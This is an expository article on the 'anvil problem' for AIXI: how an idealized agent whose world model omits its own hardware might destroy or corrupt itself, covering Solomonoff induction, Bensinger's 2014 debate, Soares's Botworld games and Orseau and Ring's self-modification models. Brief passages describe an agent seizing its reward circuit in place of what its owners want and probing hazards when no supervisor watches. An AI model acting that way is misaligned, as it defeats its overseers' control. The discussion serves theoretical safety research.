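# The anvil problem: world models that leave out their own hardware

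## What AIXI is and why an anvil is a problem for it

The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its world, learns from what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, and theorists use it as a limiting case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the objection. He wrote that AIXI and AIXItl, a cut-down version that runs in finite time, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads", out of curiosity about the result, since neither can represent an event in the outside world that would "change the computational structure of their own operations".

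In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Joshua Fox traces the remark to a comment of 15 March 2008 under "Qualitatively Confused", Yudkowsky's blog essay about belief and probability. A reader had claimed that one could build a working AI out of AIXItl with enough computing time, and Yudkowsky mentioned the anvil in his reply. The name had appeared in print by 2012, in a book chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Fox. The worry may be older than the image, since Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, listed the peculiarities of mortal, embodied agents among the topics for his closing remarks.

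Yudkowsky's sentence claims that AIXI cannot represent damage to its own workings and that it will therefore damage itself. The first claim could be true and the second false, and people have argued ever since about whether the second follows. Theorists still build on AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats the theory to which AIXI belongs as the end point of the scale of machine intelligence.

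### Solomonoff induction

AIXI's way of predicting comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out in the 1960s how to forecast the next symbol of any sequence without knowing in advance what produces it. Take the data so far as a string of bits, *x*. Consider every program that a fixed universal computer could run, and keep the ones whose output begins with *x*. Give each surviving program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and add the weights up:

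$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal computer, *p* a program, ℓ(*p*) its length, and *x*\* any output that starts with *x*. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*). This is the share of the weight of all programs whose output starts with *x* that belongs to those that output a 1 next.

The weight 2^(-ℓ) is the chance of producing a given program of length ℓ by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, a principle that Hutter credits to Epicurus. He also reports that if the data come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge quickly to the true probabilities.

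That condition matters a great deal for the anvil problem. A predictor's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it can give nonzero probability. Solomonoff's class includes everything a program can generate, but the guarantee holds only if the true world is in the class.

### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent acts on its environment, whereas Solomonoff's predictor only observes. In each cycle *t*, the agent sends an action *a*ₜ, and the environment then returns a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation *o*ₜ and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. Hutter says he includes the reward because people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what counts as good.

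The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it mixes all of them together. In the form in which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives it, the mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here ν is a candidate environment, and 𝓜 is the class of all candidates, which contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate ever more closely from below. The subscript 1:*t* means "from cycle 1 to cycle *t*", so ν(*e*₁:ₜ ‖ *a*₁:ₜ) is the probability that ν would produce these percepts if the agent took these actions. *K*(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the choice of universal computer, but switching to another changes it by at most a constant. The mixture ξ is a weighted average of all the candidates' forecasts. Its total probability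 can be less than 1, and theorists have since interpreted the missing part as the chance that no further percept arrives.

The double bar separates percepts, on its left, from actions, on its right. An environment assigns probabilities to the percepts but not to the actions, which come from outside it.

Learning is Bayesian updating on this mixture. After *t* cycles the weight of environment ν is

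$$w_\nu=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}$$

that is, its starting weight times the probability it gave to what actually happened, divided by the total. Suppose one environment has a description 10 bits long and produces percepts like tosses of a fair coin, while another has a description 14 bits long and produces a fixed pattern. At the start the coin weighs 2⁴, or 16, times as much as the pattern. Every percept that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's standing relative to the coin, because the pattern gave that percept probability 1 and the coin gave it one half. After four such percepts the two are level, and after ten the pattern weighs 64 times as much. One percept that breaks the pattern puts a zero into the product, and the pattern is gone for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* pictures the process as an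 agent that at birth admits every possible environment and then narrows the class down as data come in.

It remains to choose an action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the optimal choice for a single environment whose probabilities add up to 1. Hutter's original AIXI has the mixture ξ in that environment's place:

$$\pi^{*}_{\xi}(h_t)\in\arg\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}r_i$$

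A policy π is a function from histories to actions, and *h*ₜ is the history of all actions and percepts up to cycle *t*. The horizon *m* is the last cycle the agent plans for. The final sum adds up the rewards still to come. Each max selects the best action at its point in the future, and each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might do next, weighted by ξ. The "arg max" returns the action with the best expected total, and the ∈ allows for ties.

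The formula works backward from the last cycle. For every history that could lead up to that cycle, it averages the reward over the possible percepts for each action and keeps the best action. It then does the same for the cycle before, assuming the best choice in the cycle after it, and continues until only the present action is left to choose. The formula already accounts for the past, since an environment that contradicts what the agent has seen contributes nothing to ξ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI in one line as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

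Planning of this kind makes information valuable, which is why AIXI might try something out of curiosity, as Yudkowsky expects. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle, nobody has tried lever B, and 100 cycles remain. Sticking to A gives a total of 50. If B gives 1 every time, trying it and staying with it gives 100. If B gives nothing, the agent loses one turn and goes back to A, for a total of 49.5. Trying B is better if the chance that it is the good lever exceeds 1 in 101. With a long horizon, AIXI is therefore willing to test quite improbable ideas, provided that failure loses little reward.

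The anvil can now take the place of lever B. The 49.5 in the bad case is correct only if the agent is still working and can go back to lever A. Yudkowsky (2015) states this assumption in a short definition of AIXI. The agent maximizes its expected reward assuming that its future selves, up to the horizon, will update and maximize in the same way. In the formula, this assumption appears as the maxima to the right of the first one, each of which stands for a choice that the agent will make correctly, whatever has happened in between.

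The class 𝓜 contains environments in which, once the anvil has fallen, every observation is blank and every reward is zero no matter what the agent does. If AIXI gave those environments enough weight, it would leave the anvil alone. It is harder to explain how AIXI could come to give them that weight before the anvil has fallen, and much of the later dispute is about this.

### An agent outside its world

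Hutter's 2003 diagram shows the separation by drawing the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has its own work tape, which the other cannot reach. The definition therefore gives the environment no way to write on the agent's work tape or alter the program the agent runs.

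A formalism with this structure is dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI in just these terms: its policy is fixed, and no event in the environment overwrites it, although the actions it produces do of course respond to percepts. They liken the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. The opposite of dualistic is embedded, said of a reasoner that is a physical part of the world it reasons about. (Hutter's own article calls AIXI an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but there the word means only that the agent interacts with one.)

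*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment. It calls the gamer Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head and treat himself as an indivisible atom, because he is not part of the game. Emmy is made of the same stuff as everything around her. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She also has no clearly defined inputs and outputs separating her from it, and parts of her can change or break.

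AIXI can reason about computers. A program in 𝓜 may simulate a laboratory in full physical detail, including a computer on a bench with an anvil hanging over it, and may correctly predict that the falling anvil will destroy the computer. But no program in 𝓜 can express that this computer produces AIXI's actions. The actions appear to the right of the double bar, as inputs to the program, and they keep arriving whatever happens to the simulated computer.

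Even if someone found a way to write the agent into its own hypotheses, AIXI's uncomputability would remain an obstacle. No program, however long it runs, can work out AIXI's choices exactly. For any environment in 𝓜, a program can at least approximate the probabilities from below, with estimates that rise toward the true values. But the estimates never show how far they still have to rise, and a comparison of two actions can depend on that gap. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, and no environment in the class can contain an exact copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies this result to two AIXI agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, which now lies outside the class, so the guarantees that depend on the true environment being in the class no longer apply.

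The problem seems to remain for AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only hypotheses shorter than *l* bits that finish within time *t*, but its own computing time, according to Hutter, is of the order of *t* times 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, AIXItl needs about 10³⁰ times as long as the slowest hypothesis it may consider. This gap is finite, unlike AIXI's, but still too large for any of those hypotheses to include AIXItl's own computation.

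### Destruction, corruption and side effects

"Leaving out the hardware" can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

An anvil or a fire may destroy the machine, which ends the exchange of actions and percepts, but the formula still alternates maxima and averages until cycle *m*. This is the case the anvil brings to mind, and it is probably the easiest to imitate with an environment in AIXI's own class. An environment with blank observations and zero reward gets the payoffs of destruction about right, even though the agent in it is still taking actions.

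Corruption is different because the machine keeps running, but incorrectly. A blow to the casing, a bug or a technician's intervention changes a stored value, and from then on the machine does not output the action that the policy π would give. Blank observations cannot represent this, because percepts and rewards keep coming. The error is in the formula's assumption that the best available action will follow each of them. Fox stresses this problem, noting that any real implementation may malfunction or modify itself as well as break. He objects that AIXI's definition still assumes the maximizing action will always follow.

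Damage to memory is a deeper problem, because the formula takes the history *h*ₜ as given and all of the agent's learning depends on it. Suppose a sensor monitors the storage cells that hold AIXI's memories and feeds the readings back as percepts. AIXI can learn to predict the readings, but *The Problem with AIXI* argues that it will remain certain that bodily damage will never corrupt the memories themselves. This is because its dualistic model treats the readings as output from the environment and its memories as separate from that environment.

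Even without an accident, a computer draws power, gives off heat, and takes time to produce an answer. In Hutter's cycle the agent affects the world only through its actions, so working out an action takes no time or energy and has no side effects. But a system that forecasts tomorrow's peak load on a regional electricity grid, and runs in a large data center on that grid, has to include its own consumption to get the right answer. This looks like the least serious of the omissions for AIXI, because a regular side effect leaves traces in the percepts, and the class is rich enough to include a world with an extra load on the grid that varies in the right pattern. The omission could be worse for a system whose designers decide in advance what its world model may contain and leave out the data center, since no amount of data would then add it.

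### A predictor that takes no actions

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a system called a scientist AI, which would keep something like the predictive half of AIXI. It would build a model of the world from data and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals and choose no actions, so it would lack AIXI's row of maxima, where Yudkowsky's objection applies, and would have no reason to lift an anvil. Yet it would still run on particular chips in a data center with a power supply, and this hardware can fail, miscalculate and load the grid. If the world model leaves the hardware out, does the system give wrong probabilities, and about which events? How much harm can a wrong probability do when the system never acts?

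## 2000 to 2014: a defect in the world model or a hazard of trial and error

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the anvil remark into a full argument in a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong. The main post, *The Problem with AIXI* (March 2014), is a dialogue in which Bensinger, speaking partly for Yudkowsky, answers a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia. Real defenders of AIXI replied in the comments, some with better arguments than Xia's.

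Few of them disputed that an AIXI with no experience of the world could destroy itself, but they disagreed about why. Bensinger blamed AIXI's hypotheses, none of which can describe AIXI's own computation as a physical process. His critics blamed trial and error, because an agent that can learn which acts are fatal only by trying them will sometimes destroy itself, however good its hypotheses are.

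### Bensinger's case

Any reasoner needs a rule that connects its picture of the world with its own experience, which Bensinger calls a bridge hypothesis. People often revise theirs. Someone who hears ringing may look for the telephone before concluding that the ringing is in their ears. AIXI has a single bridge rule, that it senses whatever symbol the environment program prints, and it can never revise this rule. It can therefore consider different hypotheses about which program is running, but not the hypothesis that sensing a 3 is the same thing as a certain pattern of bits inside one of those programs.

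Bensinger wanted hypotheses with two parts, a simple set of physical laws and a simple bridge rule that specifies which physical process is the reasoner. AIXI's replacement would look for the simplest universe in which something like itself would come to have its data, whereas AIXI looks for the simplest program that prints the data. Bensinger had no formula for this. When Xia objects that the replacement might turn out even worse, he calls the worry reasonable but answers that this would not make AIXI any less flawed.

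He listed three symptoms of the defect. AIXI expects its percepts to go on for ever. It cares only about percepts, so once it understands the circuit that registers its rewards, it will prefer seizing that circuit to doing what its owners want. And it sees no connection between its processor and its thinking, so it has no reason to repair or improve the processor for the sake of thinking better. An AIXI that understood batteries perfectly would still not conclude that its reasoning stops when its own battery runs down. (Agents without this blind spot can seize their rewards too, so that symptom is poor evidence for the diagnosis.)

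An obvious repair for the first symptom is to allow programs that halt. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still give more weight to simpler programs that don't. Suppose one program reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far, and a copy of it has an extra 20-bit clause that makes it halt when the anvil lands. The copy starts with 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the original's weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until the impact, so no earlier observation can change that ratio. AIXI therefore goes into the experiment with odds of about a million to one against its percepts ending. Bensinger says that for AIXI, expecting death is like expecting the word PINEAPPLE after a long run of numbers.

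Cyan, a commenter who works as a statistician, thought that Bensinger had assigned the extra bits to the wrong hypothesis. A program that encodes ordinary physics already predicts what an anvil does to a camera, a cable and a memory chip. To predict that percepts continue regardless, it needs a clause that exempts one particular computer from physics, and that clause adds bits. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI takes seriously must single out that computer anyway, to specify where in the simulated world AIXI's percepts come from. Cyan agreed but distinguished the location of the percepts, which AIXI can learn correctly, from immunity to anvils, which is false and makes a program longer.

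Cyan seems to be right in this exchange, at least about percepts. A program that reads AIXI's percepts off the wires of a simulated camera will find no signal there after the anvil falls, which is enough to make the anvil unattractive. But as another commenter on the series noted, what the program reads off a wrecked machine depends on how it locates the percepts in its simulated world. If its rule is "the electric field at these points in space", it still returns values after the capacitors there are gone, and the data from before the impact cannot show which rule is right. Bensinger was also too strict in saying that AIXI's class contains no sequences that end. Some of its programs compute for ever without printing another symbol, which is one source of the missing probability in AIXI's mixture.

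His point about computation is harder to answer. He told Cyan that AIXI can consider every hypothesis about what the physical world is like, but not every hypothesis about where it is in that world.

### The crushed twin

People learn about their own deaths from the deaths of others. Bensinger sees others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and draws conclusions about a class of beings that includes him. He argues that two physically identical machines running AIXI could not do this with each other, because neither can treat the other's computation as evidence about its own.

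Commenters tested this with a case in which machine A watches an anvil crush machine B, its exact copy. According to cromulented, A learns nothing about its own death, because B's destruction does not stop A's percepts and only gives A one more camera image. The commenter matheist, who had found most of Bensinger's answers convincing, replied with a case in which several AIXItls share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each plugs into the others' streams of observations and rewards. After some years, the shortest program that accounts for everything one machine has seen may well be one that computes all the streams, including its own, in the same way. If an anvil then crushes one machine and the others read the garbage in its stream, each of them should expect garbage in its own stream after an anvil crushes it, and so avoid anvils.

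Nobody in the thread answered this, and it looks right as an account of percepts. A single rule that maps hardware to percepts for all ten machines is shorter than a rule for nine of them plus an exception for the tenth. AIXItl can benefit from the shorter rule without representing any of the machines as itself.

Two other commenters reached a similar conclusion without a twin. Itaibn0 imagined one AIXI running on several synchronized machines in different cities. When one machine broke, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act in that city, and it could extrapolate to losing all of them. Dankane supposed that AIXI finds a computer whose outputs always match AIXI's actions, and tests the connection by altering the computer slightly at a harmless moment. Bensinger found dankane's story reasonable, but said that AIXI would still treat the computer only as a tool, like a shovel, and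 would take risks with it that nobody takes with their own brain. Dankane answered that AIXI would at least predict that its actions have no effect once the computer is gone, and that this is reason enough to be careful.

AIXI can probably learn to avoid destruction, but alteration is a different problem. One of three AIXI researchers to whom Bensinger had shown a draft argued that AIXI can handle alteration too. If, from cycle 718 on, a fault makes the robot stretch out its left arm whenever AIXI chooses the right, AIXI will believe that it chose the right arm and will see the left one move. To AIXI, this is just another environment, and its class of environments includes it as long as a program can compute the effect of the fault.

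The reply works for damage between AIXI's choice and its arm, but it does not obviously work for damage that changes how AIXI chooses. Suppose that a fault wipes out AIXI's last thousand percepts and leaves the rest of the machine running. From then on, it acts as AIXI would with a shorter memory. An environment that reproduced those actions would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do exactly. Some programs may come close, but AIXI would have to give them a lot of weight before the fault, when they predict nothing that simpler programs do not.

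One commenter on the series argued that learning more about the hardware could even make AIXI more dangerous to itself. If AIXI traced every circuit in its own machine, it would find some that carry its actions out and its percepts in, which it knows it needs, and others that compute which action to take. In AIXI's model the actions arrive from outside the physical world, so the second group would seem to do nothing except draw power, give off heat and endanger the useful circuits next to them. A careful AIXI would therefore cut them out. The response was that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so every computable agent has to treat part of itself as a black box, and a sensible one leaves alone what it does not understand. The first commenter replied that the agent can only do this if it already knows which parts are itself.

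The parasite case is good evidence for Bensinger's diagnosis because the agent is well informed and cautious and still destroys itself. But the case depends on AIXI giving little weight to programs in which cutting out those circuits ends its influence on the world, and nobody in the debate showed how much weight it would give them.

### Could experience or training save it?

V_V, the strongest opponent in the comments, argued that the anvil problem has nothing to do with self-models. An environment is ergodic, roughly, if a learner can always recover from its mistakes. Proofs that a learning algorithm approaches the best possible behavior usually assume ergodicity. Without it, any learner can die before it discovers that an act is fatal. For example, a learner might be in a room where the only way out is to press one of two buttons. The left button kills in one possible world, and the right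 button kills in another. Any rule for the first press fails in one of these worlds, even if the learner has a perfect self-model. V_V said that humans get by on innate fears and teaching, and that something comparable should work for AIXI. Cyan added that small children make this kind of mistake and survive only because their parents watch them.

Bensinger replied that a newborn may drop the anvil because it has too little data, whereas a Cartesian may drop it because it started from a bad distribution over hypotheses. He claimed that no amount of data or computing power would correct this. He told Cyan that his own criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. V_V conceded that Bensinger's distinction might matter, but only for self-modification. The exchange ended on a mathematical question, whether enough experience would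 correct AIXI's error, and neither side had a proof in 2014.

Xia proposes correcting AIXI's behavior without changing its beliefs. Hutter had suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward button, and Xia would have that person lower the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil or wanders toward a volcano. Peterdjones, a commenter, made the same case by analogy with human pain, which is an imperfect signal but keeps most people from doing suicidal things.

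Bensinger raises several difficulties. A supervisor can punish only the dangers that he recognizes. Small punishments on the way to a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information may jump to find out whether there is one. To deter AIXI as much as death should, the expected punishment must be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, or about 100 if 100 cycles remain with at most 1 unit of reward in each. Fear of that punishment might then govern everything AIXI does. AIXI would also notice that the punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It would try the cliff edge with nobody watching and find that no punishment follows.

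A later commenter thought that a preference for simple hypotheses would solve most of this problem. If rewards fall near fire, lava, acid and sharks, "damage to this body lowers reward" is a shorter hypothesis than one that lists those four hazards and exempts anvils. This argument answers the worry about unforeseen dangers fairly well. It is weaker against the worry about the button, because "reward falls when the supervisor sees danger" is also short, and in this arrangement it is true.

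One of Xia's stranger ideas for frightening AIXI is to start it in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger objects that AIXI will either test this belief and find it false or be too frightened to test it, in which case the false belief will distort its other judgments. His exchange with Peterdjones ended in a disagreement about aims. Peterdjones wanted an acceptable rate of accidents, like the rate people accept for themselves. Bensinger wanted to know why the accidents happen, since designers can never remove all of an agent's ignorance but might be able to remove a bias in its starting assumptions.

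A training phase would require less of the supervisor. Xia would expose AIXI to many barely safe hardware changes, such as placing a magnet next to a fuse, which slows its right arm, until it has a correct model of its machine. Hutter seems to think something like this would happen without a special training program. Cole Wyeth, who later worked with him on the problem, reported in a comment that Hutter does not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand holding the pen, so it will model its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its action bits.

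Bensinger's concern is that AIXI cannot learn from tampering with its memory if the tampering also removes the memory of the tampering. Xia answers that one can punish AIXI for getting close, and that a predictor that has seen eight deadly things will do well on the ninth. Bensinger concedes that a Solomonoff predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then perhaps endless zeros, so it can predict an endless blank. But he doubts that a working robot's history would ever look so orderly, since every past run of zeros in it has eventually given way to a 1. Xia's training therefore helps with hazards that resemble the lessons, but Bensinger's objection still holds for changes to the reasoning itself, which the lessons cannot safely include.

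The last reply is that most people have also believed that they survive death. Houshalter made this point, and Gunnar_Zarncke argued that humans grasp death no more deeply than AIXI does. Bensinger answered that if this were so, adults would routinely drop anvils on their heads. V_V, by contrast, argued that a belief in an immortal soul need not lead anyone to act on it, since religious people wear helmets on building sites and go to the hospital when they are ill. Lumifer pointed out that most religions forbid suicide, but V_V doubted that a ban could explain the helmets.

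The human case supports V_V on behavior. Evolution gave people a fear of death that does not depend on their theory of the mind, and designers could give a machine something similar. But the human case does not show that a mistaken theory is harmless where behavior does depend on it. Bensinger mentions people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but think that complete destruction frees it. They predict the effects of a stroke correctly and those of death wrongly, which is roughly the error he expects from AIXI.

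### A game that AIXItl cannot win

Bensinger and his critics were arguing mostly about what AIXI would believe. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015), a MIRI technical report, treats belief and action as separate problems. A game that Nate Soares published in 2014 shows why action raises further problems. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots each run a program on a simulated register machine. The machine's registers are memory slots, including one for the running program and one for the robot's output.

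Two robots, Rob and Omega, share a world of two cells for a round of five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of the cargo in the left cell at the end, if Rob is there. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep the bargain. Rob may be running a program too large for Omega to simulate, so Omega inspects only the first eight registers of Rob's machine. They must contain, in a fixed and easily checked layout, a short program that drops Rob's cargo on the next step and then waits one step. After that, the short program may hand control to anything stored in the remaining registers.

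To win, Rob has to go to the right-hand cell, arrange Rob's registers for inspection, drop its cargo in the third step, pick up Omega's in the fourth and return home in the fifth. A tiny program written for the purpose does this. Soares then supposed that Rob runs a very large AIXItl, with Rob's input as its percepts and the output register as its actions. The round repeats with Rob's memory intact, so AIXItl has all the time it needs to learn the rules, but it never gets the $100. AIXItl's actions reach only the output register, while Omega inspects registers that hold AIXItl's program, and AIXItl cannot set that program aside even for one turn. A full AIXI in an uncomputable Botworld would fail for the same reason.

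Soares offered a less artificial version, the Heating Up game. Two players, Rob and Omega, each earn 2 if they cooperate. Rob can earn 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a long computation, which warms Rob's processor. A suspicious Omega defects whenever it senses the warmth, which leaves each player with 1. A clever player would skip the computation and take the 2. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs before every move, so its processor is always hot and a suspicious Omega always defects against it.

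Commenters attacked the game from several sides:

- **The fault lies in the wiring.** One objector noted that any robot running AIXItl needs a component that turns AIXItl's output into movements and memory changes. If that component cannot write to the right registers, no intelligence will help, just as no human can rewrite his own brain by force of will. Soares replied that this was what he meant. An AIXItl inside the world has an output, its own program, that it does not control, so Hutter's proof that it beats every other program of its size and speed does not apply to it there.
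- **The small program wins by inside knowledge.** AlexMennen observed that its author knew the rules of the game. An AIXItl with access to its own program would almost certainly wreck itself before it had learned anything. This is V_V's point about irreversible mistakes again, and Soares did not claim to have an agent that avoids it.
- **A backup would get round the problem.** Another commenter proposed to let AIXItl write a temporary program for the robot, run it until it halts, and then restore AIXItl from a stored copy. AIXItl could then rewrite the robot's registers and remain AIXItl. The commenter admitted that it would still not understand that it could die or lose the backup. Soares thought that such a variant could probably be made useful, but that it was a backward way to study self-modification.

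An objector suggested that in the Heating Up game, Rob could run hot in every round and still cooperate, so that Omega would learn nothing from the temperature. That might work against an Omega that adapts, but Soares had in mind one whose rule is fixed and known.

Cyan raised a deeper objection, that the game showed AIXItl cannot *do* something, whereas Bensinger had claimed that a Solomonoff predictor cannot *learn* something that a human can. Soares answered that his post made no claim about learning. He saw the problem as one of the prior, the weights that a reasoner gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. He thought AIXItl would notice how closely the contents of its memory chips track its reasoning, but would still give up nothing to protect the chips from a cosmic ray, because it assumes that its future reasoning will be sound.

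Cyan then tried to write a program that would prove Soares wrong by simulating the whole room, including the robot, down to the voltages on the wires. The program simulates the room up to the voltage on AIXI's input but not through to AIXI's output, because AIXI's formula supplies the action at every step. Cyan had found the Cartesian boundary and conceded the point. Later, after reading one of Hutter's introductions more closely, Cyan became unsure again whether the formula has to work this way.

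### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Soares's 2015 report starts from Solomonoff's problem, which has an exact statement. An environment is any program *M* that prints bits. A predictor *A* sees the bits so far and gives a probability *A*ₜ that the next one, *M*ₜ, is a 1. Its score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to what actually happened, and then averages over all environments, with more weight for the simple ones:

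$$S_M(A)=\sum_{t}\big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big],\qquad SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

Here ⟨*M*⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify *M*. A predictor that gives probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1 scores about −0.11 if it is 1 and −2.30 if it is not, and a perfect predictor scores 0. Hutter's problem uses the same environments and weights but scores an agent by the total reward it collects. Soares calls the prediction problem the induction problem and Hutter's the interaction problem. In both, the agent is outside the environment, and Soares asks what each problem would look like if the agent were inside it.

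Every part of the definition of induction fails when the predictor is part of the world. Hardly any program *M* contains the predictor, so the sum should run only over those that do, but nobody has a precise account of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The score does not obviously make sense either, because the world and the predictor can now change each other. It is unclear whether the predictor should get credit for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict. The weights need a measure of simplicity over possible realities, and discoveries in physics may change which realities we consider possible.

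Solomonoff's ideal predictor also succeeds because it is larger than any world it considers, which is impossible for a predictor inside the world. A bounded predictor such as AIXItl has much the same problem, because it still runs longer than any hypothesis it may consider. Soares concludes that it would "assign zero probability to its own existence". An embedded predictor has to reason about a world that it cannot compute, and in 2015 there was no satisfactory theory of how to do so. A predictor that rules out the exact truth can still find a smaller program that comes close to it, so the zero probability matters less than it appears to. Matheist's room full of machines relies on such an approximation.

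The interaction problem adds the question of what an agent could have done. AIXI can run a program on any sequence of actions and observe the output. An agent that is a deterministic part of a deterministic world will do one particular thing, and Soares asks what it means to say what would have happened if it had done another. In his later version of the Heating Up game, a box gives one prize for the honest action and ten for an action that requires cracking a code, but destroys the prizes if it senses too much heat. The payoff depends on how the agent computes its choice as well as on the choice itself, which Hutter's framework cannot express.

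A system that only predicts does not face the interaction problem, because it performs no experiments and so cannot destroy itself through one. If irreversible trial and error were AIXI's only problem, as V_V held, removing its ability to act would solve it.

The induction problem, however, does not involve actions. A predictor whose hypotheses leave out its own computation has that gap even if it only answers questions. If it reasons as Soares expects AIXItl to, it will forecast as though a cosmic ray could not change its forecasts. Cyan and matheist gave good reasons to think that a predictor can learn from data how hardware damage affects its percepts, but much weaker reasons to think that it can learn how damage affects the computation that turns those percepts into predictions.

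## 2011 to 2016: formal models of agents that can be altered or die

Formal models of agents that the world can damage already existed when Bensinger and his critics argued in 2014 about whether AIXI could understand damage to itself. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then working in Paris, and Mark Ring, of a Swiss AI institute, wrote four papers on the subject in 2011 and 2012. They started from AIXI and moved it into its environment in stages, first the program, then the memory, and finally the computer that runs it. The pair won an award at the field's main conference in both years, according to Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

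### A program that the agent can change

The earliest paper is Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, eds., 2011). In its model, the agent's program is part of the world, where the environment can read it but not change it, and the agent can replace it. Orseau and Ring compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but value different things. The first maximizes reward, as AIXI does, the second pursues a fixed goal, the third tries to predict its next observation correctly, and the fourth tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

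Orseau and Ring then described an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely proposes an operation that will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal for ever, but as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* says that a utility maximizer would accept, because no other option yields as much utility. If it had misjudged the offer, it would get very little utility, since it could no longer act.

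Lever A, from the discussion of AIXI's formula, gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, or 50 over 100 remaining cycles. Suppose a genuine gambit gives 1 per cycle, or 100 in all, and a fraudulent one gives nothing but still turns the agent into a stone. An agent that knows what the operation does to its program will accept only if the offer is more likely genuine than not. AIXI calculates as if it will choose the best action in every later cycle, so it expects to lose only one turn to a fraud and then go back to lever A. Unless it already gives weight to environments in which its later actions have no effect, it accepts if the chance that the offer is genuine exceeds 1 in 101.

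Ring and Orseau's companion paper in the same volume, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, reports that a notion of mortality emerged from this model. The agent can die in the sense that it can change its code so that it can no longer pursue its utility function, even though it still receives percepts. Orseau and Ring present their conclusions as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than proofs, which would have needed much more formal machinery and space.

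### A program that the world can change

In the companion paper, the environment can write to the agent's program too. In each cycle the agent outputs an action together with a proposed next program. The environment returns an observation together with the program that will actually run next. After a history *h*, the agent values an action *a* by

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\Big[w\,u(hao)+v\big(hao,\;c(hao)\big)\Big]$$

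Here ρ is the agent's probability for what the environment returns, *u* is its utility function, and *w* is a weight that depends on how far in the future the cycle is. The return *o* consists of the observation *o*′ and the new program *c*.

This agent differs from AIXI in the last term, which contains *c*(*hao*), the action that the returned program would choose, where AIXI's formula has a maximum. If a blow to the casing would leave a program that always stretches out the left arm, the agent values the blow by what a machine running that program can earn. AIXI's formula cannot represent such a fault.

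*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates the future by the agent's current utility function. Ring and Orseau's formula, published five years earlier, meets both conditions, because *c* stands for the modified program and *u* is the agent's current utility function. AIXI does not meet the first condition. An agent that evaluated the future by whatever utility function it would have by then could switch to one that is easy to satisfy.

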